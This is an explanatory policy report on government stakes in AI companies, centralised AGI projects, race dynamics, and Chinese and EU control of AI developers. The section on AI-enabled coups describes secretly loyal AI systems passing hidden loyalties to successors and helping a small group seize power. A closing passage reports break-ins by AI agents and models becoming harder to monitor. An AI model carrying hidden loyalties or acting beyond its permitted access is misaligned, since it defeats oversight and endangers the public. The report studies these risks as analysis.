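Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected that the plan would legitimise giving founders and early investors enormous wealth or influence, even though many of them had made the world less safe by starting the race. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to that risk. The company's value has since risen 1,500-fold, though early investors gained less because later share sales diluted their holdings.

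Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, perhaps by an extra 10 per cent above $1 trillion. This approach would leave early investors extraordinarily rich, so it addresses the worry about breaking rules better than the worry about rewarding recklessness. Dai's objection applies equally to nationalisation at a fair price, which would pay the same people in cash. Only a tax like Senator Sanders's or a seizure like Ackerman's would avoid rewarding them, but both would be much harder to get through Congress and the courts.

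### The free-market objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute considers equity stakes, profit-sharing deals and outright takeovers versions of the same mistake. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, so many companies need to try different ones and let customers decide. Once the government owns part of the industry, in his view, officials have to choose which firms and methods to support. Thierer would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

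The American telephone network is a good example for opponents of public ownership. The government took it over in 1918 and put the Post Office in charge, then raised charges and gave the network back within about a year. The internet is a good example for supporters, because it grew out of a Defense Department project. But the government paid for research and later let private companies compete, which is very different from owning all the companies.

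The argument about discovery is strong when a failed experiment harms only the people who paid for it, but weaker when an experiment might harm everyone, since the market would reveal the danger too late. Even then, a regulator could forbid the experiment without owning the laboratory. Thierer prefers taxes, but a tax on profits collects little from a company that is growing quickly and losing money, whereas an ownership stake gives the public something before the profits arrive.

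The American Action Forum worries that suppliers might choose their products to please the White House, and that the government's directors would sit on the boards of competing companies, which antitrust law normally forbids because the companies might then coordinate. But some coordination could be useful for AI safety, because a common owner could slow all the companies down at once. Senator Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, so it might prevent such a slowdown, which is one of the best reasons for owning all of them.

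Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, criticises Trump's version in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) as a demand for a cut in exchange for not attacking the companies. The timing gives this some support, since news of OpenAI's offer came six days after the company had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD had also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences. But Altman had suggested a public stake in early 2025, long before any of OpenAI's models faced restrictions. He may have been seeking goodwill in advance, or may have sincerely supported the idea.

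Masnick also asks who will lose if AI shares crash. If the shares were a gift, the public would face little direct risk because it paid nothing for them. The danger would come later, if Congress had begun to rely on the dividends to fund schools or health care. Masnick's other complaint is that investors who called Biden's mild AI rules socialist have kept quiet about Trump's plans. They may well be hypocrites, but that has no bearing on whether a public stake is a good idea.

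### Whether an owner would restrain its own company

A government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit one of its models, as Axios pointed out. A larger stake would strengthen that interest. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, a government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, a tiny part of a federal budget of around $7 trillion. Senator Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment to each American would fall from about $1,000 to $900, a cut that voters would notice.

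Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the size of the payment has become one of the main issues in state politics. A national AI dividend might similarly lead millions of people to want AI companies to grow as fast as possible.

The government already has a financial interest in successful companies because it takes 21 per cent of their taxable profits, a larger claim than OpenAI offered. But the tax applies to all companies, so officials gain little by favouring one. A stake in OpenAI alone would give them a reason to delay a model from Anthropic, or at least give Anthropic a reason to suspect them of doing so.

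There is also a good argument that public owners would be more careful. A disaster could cause far greater losses than a private company can bear, and a government would have to deal with all of them. If officials weighed all of their citizens' losses, they would delay some releases that would be profitable for a private company. But officials also think about the next election and competition with China, and either could make them hurry.

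State ownership has a mixed record of restraining companies in other industries. Japan's finance ministry supervises the tobacco business and holds more than a third of Japan Tobacco's shares, and the country was slow to restrict smoking in restaurants. Sweden's state-owned alcohol shops close on Sundays and don't try to increase their sales, because Parliament created the monopoly to limit drinking. Government owners may therefore restrain a company when the law makes restraint its purpose and nobody's budget depends on its growth. If a government bought an AI company to beat China, the company's purpose would instead be to advance quickly.

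In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that it was too lenient a regulator, and in 1974 Congress split it in two and gave safety to a separate body. A government that wanted both money from AI and control over it could divide the roles in a similar way. The Treasury would hold non-voting shares, and a separate agency, whose budget didn't depend on the dividends, would decide on the release of AI models. Senator Sanders's bill would instead give one commission control of both the fund and the shareholder votes.

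## A single government-led AGI project

Sanders's fund would own half of every large AI company, but the companies would still compete. A centralised project would end that competition inside the United States by pooling the best researchers, chips and model weights. Supporters think this would be safer than a commercial race and harder for spies to steal from. Opponents fear that it would give whoever ran it more power than anyone has ever had.

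### Aschenbrenner's case for a merger

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for a single government-led AGI project in *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, he says because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document that the company considered sensitive. He then founded an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore has inside knowledge of a leading laboratory and a financial interest in people believing that AGI is close.

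Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete within years, and doubts that a private company could keep its model weights from a foreign state that made stealing them its top priority. He thinks protecting them would require researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and that the government might have to guard the data centres. He also thinks no chief executive or non-profit board should command what would at first be the world's most powerful weapon.

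Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a government project rests on the need for fast decisions. During an intelligence explosion, someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as spies report that China has stolen the weights. Competing companies would find it hard to agree on a delay, and he thinks regulators would be too slow. He is confident that start-ups would handle this worse than a government, though not that a government would handle it well.

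He expects Washington to act late and in a rush, as it did in March 2020, when Congress went from nearly ignoring Covid to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks. A frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory might prompt a similar response. He forecasts that the project will be under way by 2028. By December 2026 Washington had moved a long way towards soft nationalisation, but the leading companies had not merged.

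Aschenbrenner's argument about command gives a good reason to fear private command of superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to feel safe under public command. He trusts government because old institutions restrain it, including the habit of generals refusing illegal orders. But he also says that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without any help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose AI had replaced most soldiers and officials would be just as free of people who might refuse orders.

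### The Commission's programme and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve.

The recommendation is more modest than its name suggests. Congress would let the government sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. None of this requires the companies to merge, and the government could end up paying several of them to race one another. The recommendation includes no safety conditions and does not name anyone to lead the project.

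A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for science. The Energy Department is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with the government's huge scientific datasets, so that researchers can train specialised models and run AI agents that test hypotheses, on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and critical materials. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

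| | Aschenbrenner's project | The Commission's programme | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence before any rival state | American leadership in AGI | Faster science |
| Role of AI companies | They merge, more or less voluntarily | They receive long contracts | They supply tools and join research teams |
| Cost | Trillions of dollars | Not specified | About $5 billion |
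| Leader | National security officials | Not specified | The Energy Department |
| State in December 2026 | A forecast | A recommendation | Running |

Genesis will cost $5 billion, according to Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. Eleven companies promised another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The companies remain separate businesses, and the order gives officials no say over their frontier models.

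Genesis could still make a later merger easier. The order requires the Energy Department to create standard agreements for sharing models with companies, rules on who owns the resulting inventions and a vetting process for everyone who uses the platform, all of which a centralised AGI project would need. But the department's computers would fall far short of what the project needed, so it would have to get most of its chips from the companies.

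### How a merger might run

The government could take over existing developers, start its own laboratory or form a partnership with companies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe these routes and add that officials might instead pick one developer as a national champion. A partnership could later turn into full nationalisation, for example if the government first wanted a lead over China and then decided it wanted a decisive strategic advantage.

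Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He writes that the companies would join "voluntarily", in quotation marks, which suggests he thinks they would have little choice. The government could offer money, security and more chips to companies that joined, and threaten to make work impossible for those that did not.

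Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the threat could come from the Defense Production Act's allocation power, though it is disputed whether the act extends that far. Officials would direct so much computing capacity to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but lose the ability to compete.

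Suppose each of five companies has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. Pooling the research capacity would give the project 200 units, five times what any one company had for research. Taking the rest would bring the total to 500, but it would also shut down services that more than a billion people use and end the revenue that pays for the chips. A government would probably leave most customers' services running unless it thought it was about to lose the race to AGI.

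Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries, and officials would have to decide whether to give them security clearances or do without them. The government can't force researchers to stay, and some might resume their work abroad.

The project could easily copy the weights of each company's models, but combining them would be hard because models with different designs can't simply be added together. It would probably choose the best model and build on it, so the companies' most valuable contribution might be their unpublished training methods. The companies would want payment for these methods and some promise that former competitors would not keep them when the project ended.

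A project inside the Pentagon would have good security and a clear chain of command, but its leaders would think first about weapons. The Energy Department has experience running secret laboratories through contractors. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm key officials but leaves most other questions about command open.

The government would keep the military uses, and Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian ones once the most dangerous period has passed. Companies might not have to wait that long if the project did only the main training and safety testing, then licensed slightly older models to many of them to adapt and sell. This would preserve some competition in products, though every company would depend on the same supplier.

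### A model of the race

One argument for merging projects is that teams cut corners when they race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, which is the speed at which it could build AI without precautions. It also chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team.

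The remaining variable is enmity, which also ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that teams know one another's capabilities and that enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 2.6 and team B has 2.0. B cannot score more than 2.0 even with no precautions, so A can choose a safety level of just under 0.6 and still come first. The chance of disaster is then about 40 per cent. If team C joins with a capability of 2.4, A must keep its safety level just under 0.2 to come first, and the chance of disaster doubles to about 80 per cent, although the technology is no more dangerous than before.

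If enmity were 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.4 against the same rivals. To win, C would have to go below 0.2, and its expected payoff would be below 0.2 as well. By letting A win, C gets a 40 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth exactly 0.2, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. In general:

*Chance of disaster = 1 − (leader's lead ÷ enmity), or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity.*

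Having more teams usually means a smaller lead, because more of them fall within the same range of capability. The table shows the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 4.

| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rival | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 23% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 32% | 17% |
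| 6 | 0.57 | 50% | 31% |

Merging the American companies would still leave two teams if China had its own. If five American companies and one Chinese company became two national projects, the risk at full enmity would fall from 50 to 23 per cent. But the merger might also increase enmity, since the American government presumably minds losing to China more than Google minds losing to OpenAI. If enmity were 0.25 among the six companies and 1 between the two governments, the merger would raise the risk from 17 to 23 per cent.

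These percentages depend on an invented range of capabilities, so only their direction means much. The model also leaves out several things that matter for a merger:

- A team with no rivals is perfectly safe in the model, but a real monopoly could cause a disaster through incompetence or because nobody knew how to make its AI safe.
- Precautions always slow a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product.
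- The teams cannot steal from one another, agree on limits or obey a regulator.
- A merged team would pool its members' chips and might gain a much longer lead, which would let it be more careful.
- The winner's victory counts as a success if its AI works as intended, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

A larger possible disaster might not make the teams more careful either. In a later model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Each player would be hurt just as badly if its rival caused the disaster, so it has less reason to hold back alone.

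### One project compared with several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They found few effects that clearly favour either side.

| Issue | How one project might help | What might cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | There would be no Western competitors | Regulation could also restrain companies, and competition can reward safety |
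| Racing with China | Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans down |
| Theft | Spies would have fewer places to attack, and the state would guard them | A single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | A good design could limit the harm | The project could later ignore its own limits |

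Speeding up American AI could reduce racing with China. A country two years ahead can stop for a year to work on safety and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead can hardly stop at all. However, a government that had created a project to beat China might find a pause politically impossible even with a long lead.

One building is easier to protect from theft than five, but a single project with more staff and data centres than the five companies combined could give spies more people to bribe and more equipment to tamper with. Hadshar and Davidson think that stealing from a single project would be more difficult, but that China would try harder. They expect centralisation to be more effective against terrorists and small states, which have fewer resources.

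Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project because it could concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they want to sell their best models to as many people as possible. A single project would have neither incentive. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president has more time for one laboratory than for five. Rules could require the project to sell access and accept outside checks, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make it obey those rules once it had enormous power.

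They call this only a best guess, and say that the overall effect is very unclear. One reason for doubt is that they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose that centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 5 to 10 per cent. For someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10 per cent, centralising would remove two percentage points of risk and add five. For someone who puts it at 50 per cent, it would remove ten and add five. So people who agree about the effects of centralising could still disagree about whether to do it, because they start with different estimates of the misalignment risk.

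Hadshar and Davidson's argument also depends on governments regulating several companies well. Events in 2026 give little reason to expect this, since the White House accord has no penalties and the Fable order was badly handled. But as they point out, a government that regulates badly might also run a laboratory badly. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

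They reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government could also stop the leader from pulling away by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

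Barnett and Scher oppose a national project for a different reason, and would prefer an international halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under either a national project or lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would be better at preventing misuse by terrorists, but would carry a higher risk of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime.

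Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which it could fail: losing the lead, letting dangerous abilities spread, starting a war, reaching technical limits, building misaligned AI, failing to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage, and abusing or mishandling power. If the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of these, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of avoiding all seven. The 90 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how the overall risk exceeds the risk of any single failure. They do see one advantage in a single project, which is that a government could stop it more easily than five companies if it decided that the race was too dangerous.

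### AI that helps its owners seize power

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly or reluctantly, and lawmakers got into parliament and voted the decree down within hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader with enough AI systems and robots would need fewer people to cooperate. The paper describes three dangers.

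An AI system might be openly loyal to one person. A president, for example, could order the armed forces to buy AI systems that obey the president's orders without checking whether those orders are lawful. Each purchase might look reasonable because armies expect obedience, but eventually most of the army could consist of AI systems that cannot refuse an order.

AI systems might also be secretly loyal, as in Cotra's scenario, though to a few engineers or a foreign spy as easily as to a chief executive. If AI systems were training their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without further human help. In a market with several developers, a rival's model might detect the strange behaviour, but with a single project, every ministry might use descendants of the same model, all sharing the same loyalty.

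Exclusive access would be dangerous even if the AI had no improper loyalty. A small group could use a model far better than its opponents' models to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military computers or design new weapons. A company with a commercial rival has some reason to release its best model soon, but a single project could keep its best model to itself for as long as its leaders liked.

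One proposal is for developers and governments to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. In a centralised project, this could mean preventing any official from changing a model's instructions alone, logging every use by senior staff, and giving Congress and the courts AI as good as the president's.

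Some of these safeguards conflict with other aims of the project. Giving more institutions access also gives spies more targets. An AI that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, possibly in the middle of a war, and the Pentagon has already objected to Claude refusing requests from government users. No one has a reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty in an AI, either. Sharing access seems the most robust of these protections, because it works even if the inspectors miss something.

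### Brakes inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise and asks how to make a centralised project safer. The project would have one clear advantage over companies, because it could set a single threshold for stopping work without the risk that a less careful American competitor would carry on.

Technical staff would report on their models every quarter, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one American agencies use for threats to national security. In its first year, the agencies' channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

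Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have to stop before a large training run, after the main stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving it more access or computing power. At each checkpoint, the staff would have to make an evidence-based case that continuing was safe, and a board would have to agree by more than a simple majority.

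Congress would give this board its power by law. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts on it, and suggests borrowing from the design of the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board could forbid a training run. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and another would study China's progress. Neither team would build AI, because people who want to build it faster have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is.

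The checkpoints would be most important, and hardest to apply, during an intelligence explosion. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause.

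It's hard to imagine a government accepting that pause after spending trillions to beat China. The board could insist on it, but a president who could dismiss its members might replace them. Congress would have to protect the board before work began, while the president still needed Congress to fund the project. The plan also leaves concentration of power largely outside its scope. For an attempted takeover from inside, it suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention, neither of which would help much if the president was leading the attempt.

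### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Supporters of a single project often point to the Manhattan Project as evidence that the American government can carry out such an effort. The project started slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for research, after months of waiting. In 1941 a British report found that a bomb was feasible, but American officials ignored it for months. The full effort began that December and produced a working bomb in under four years.

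The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and, according to Barnett and Scher, took about half a per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. The same share of today's GDP is roughly $155 billion. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are nearly six times that, though they are spread over several years. In the 1940s only a government would pay for uranium plants that might never work. Private investors are already paying for AI, so the need for public money is a weaker reason for a national project than it was then.

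**Secrecy.** Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Nobody could hide an AGI project that well, because satellites can see large data centres, the basic methods are public, and people would notice if the best-known researchers disappeared from their companies. Keeping a particular model's weights secret is more realistic, but Soviet spies obtained designs even from the Manhattan Project. Congress would be one of the few checks on an AGI project, so hiding the project from it would be a mistake, and Aschenbrenner agrees that this part of the history should not be repeated.

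Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories without knowing what they were for, whereas an AGI project would depend on a far smaller group that understood exactly what it was making. The atomic scientists joined largely because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds. Others petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Some later believed that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful. An AGI project could repeat that mistake, because estimates of Chinese progress would be its main reason for hurrying.

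**Civilian use.** Nobody was selling atomic energy in 1942, so the government had no existing industry to disrupt. After the war it kept nuclear technology to itself until a 1954 law let private companies own reactors. Aschenbrenner prefers the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. But a customer can't easily turn an airliner into a bomber, while the same AI model can help with a tax return or a cyberattack, depending on the request. The government would therefore have to keep controlling how people used the civilian version long after the emergency that justified the project had ended.

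## How China and the European Union direct AI companies

China and the European Union direct AI companies that they mostly do not own, whereas a national project would put officials in charge of the research itself. China uses many overlapping tools, some of them informal. The EU relies mainly on one published law, and most of the leading companies it regulates are American.

### China's tools

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach state steering and argues that Beijing can influence an AI company in so many ways that it has little need to seize one. Official policy also commits the state to supporting private firms alongside public ones, and a 2025 law on the private economy repeats that commitment.

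China's most formal tool is registration. Since August 2023 a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register the model with officials. The rules require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". Under the accompanying technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after officials approved a first group of models.

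This gives Beijing authority over model releases, but the rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The tests are also much stricter about politics than about hacking. DeepSeek has to follow these rules, yet one of its models complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

The Chinese government also uses computing capacity to direct AI companies. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising China's centrally owned firms is pushing them to invest in computing. It also reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing, and a national system to monitor and distribute capacity. A start-up that can't afford its own chips may come to depend on this system. Officials also influence which chips companies use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025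 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training run failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model came out late.

The state is also a large customer. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model for tasks such as processing documents. Contracts like this reward companies whose products suit officials. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has had engineers inside the National Security Agency. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle running on DeepSeek's model. Both accounts could be right, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and use them without the company's help.

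Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise at work, and many large technology companies have a party committee. In 2018 regulators shut down a joke app owned by ByteDance, which now makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. ByteDance's founder then publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the party's work at the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and got one of its three board seats. One director out of three can't win a vote alone, so the seat is probably most useful to the state as a source of information. It is unclear whether it gives the state any say over AI research.

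Chinese officials can be much blunter about people and companies leaving the country. In early 2025 they reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Later that year Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore. According to news reports, the Chinese government reviewed the sale despite the move, barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal.

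National planning affects every company more gently. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local governments, banks and state firms learn from the plan what their superiors want, and they lend and buy accordingly, but it doesn't give orders to particular laboratories. The plan is mostly meant to spread AI through the economy, which is a very different aim from building superintelligence in secret.

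### Whether Chinese AI companies are nationalised in all but name

According to the Cairo Review, American analysts often describe China's AI companies as if officials made most of the decisions involved in strategic control. The Review considers this description incomplete.

Chinese authorities decide which chatbots the public can use, and they can stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese AI company. They have less control over training, since they can press a company to use certain chips but do not appear to license training runs. They have even less control over who holds the weights, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published theirs for anyone to download. The government may well approve of this, since open models attract foreign users.

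Chinese AI companies also differ in ownership. Zhipu, which sells to many public bodies, raised more than a billion yuan (about $140 million) from state-backed investors in Hangzhou in March 2025. DeepSeek used money from its founder's hedge fund to build the model that made it famous.

The claim therefore seems exaggerated as a description of how these companies normally work, but it is closer to the truth in a crisis. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won back most of its business, while a Chinese company given a similar order would have little hope of doing the same. Outsiders may also underestimate everyday control, because a private phone call from an official leaves no public record.

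### What heavier control would cost

The main argument against tighter state control is that it would weaken the AI companies Beijing wants to direct. The Cairo Review points out that China's best laboratories need excellent engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and the freedom to try unusual designs. A company that lost its best people and spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Officials appear to know this, since Chinese policy documents stress better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes.

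DeepSeek's failed training run supports the argument, because official advice about chips seems to have delayed the company by months. But Raschka estimates that Chinese open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, so government steering so far has been compatible with fast progress. American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese companies more than their own government has. The argument would also weaken if AI took over most of the research, because a seized laboratory would then have fewer researchers to lose.

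The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures under any of five conditions:

- A company or model becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
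- The United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power, because leading laboratories rely on foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways it cannot accept.

The fourth is perhaps the most important, in the Cairo Review's view. Beijing is also most likely to be mistaken about it, because Chinese officials would have to guess what American companies were using internally. The fifth already exists in a mild form. Chinese companies have trained models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips, and Manus had moved abroad altogether. Beijing responded to Manus by blocking a sale. This fits the Cairo Review's prediction that before formal seizure Beijing would try other measures, including tighter licensing, compulsory government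 access to models, control over who gets computing power, and direct instructions to managers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU has much less influence than China over companies' daily decisions, but it has written its powers into law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, was originally going to cover only uses of AI. Lawmakers added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

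The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the law presumes, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

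The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Like developers of less powerful models, it must also keep technical documents for officials, give other developers the information they need to build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Small open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but the largest are not. Washington's testing framework, by contrast, excludes open-weight models.

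Most leading Western laboratories have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, though Meta refused. The code requires signatories to write a safety framework and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. But the companies set their own risk thresholds and run most of the tests. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the most demanding duties therefore rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. Without that capacity, the EU would have much the same problem as the auditors in the White House accord.

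### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Under *Article 91*, as published on its website, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself. According to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), procedural rules from 20 July 2026 cover the Commission's access to models, including through an API, the connection software uses to reach a model.

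If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. Its strongest measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, is to request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading answers or denies access to a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

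The maximum fine, 3 per cent of the previous year's sales, equals about 11 days of that year's sales. If a company's sales have since grown tenfold, the fine equals about one day of current sales. A fast-growing AI company might therefore worry more about bad publicity or losing European customers than about the fine.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman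 warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The main cases concern the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. No fine, withdrawal or recall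 had been announced by 6 December.

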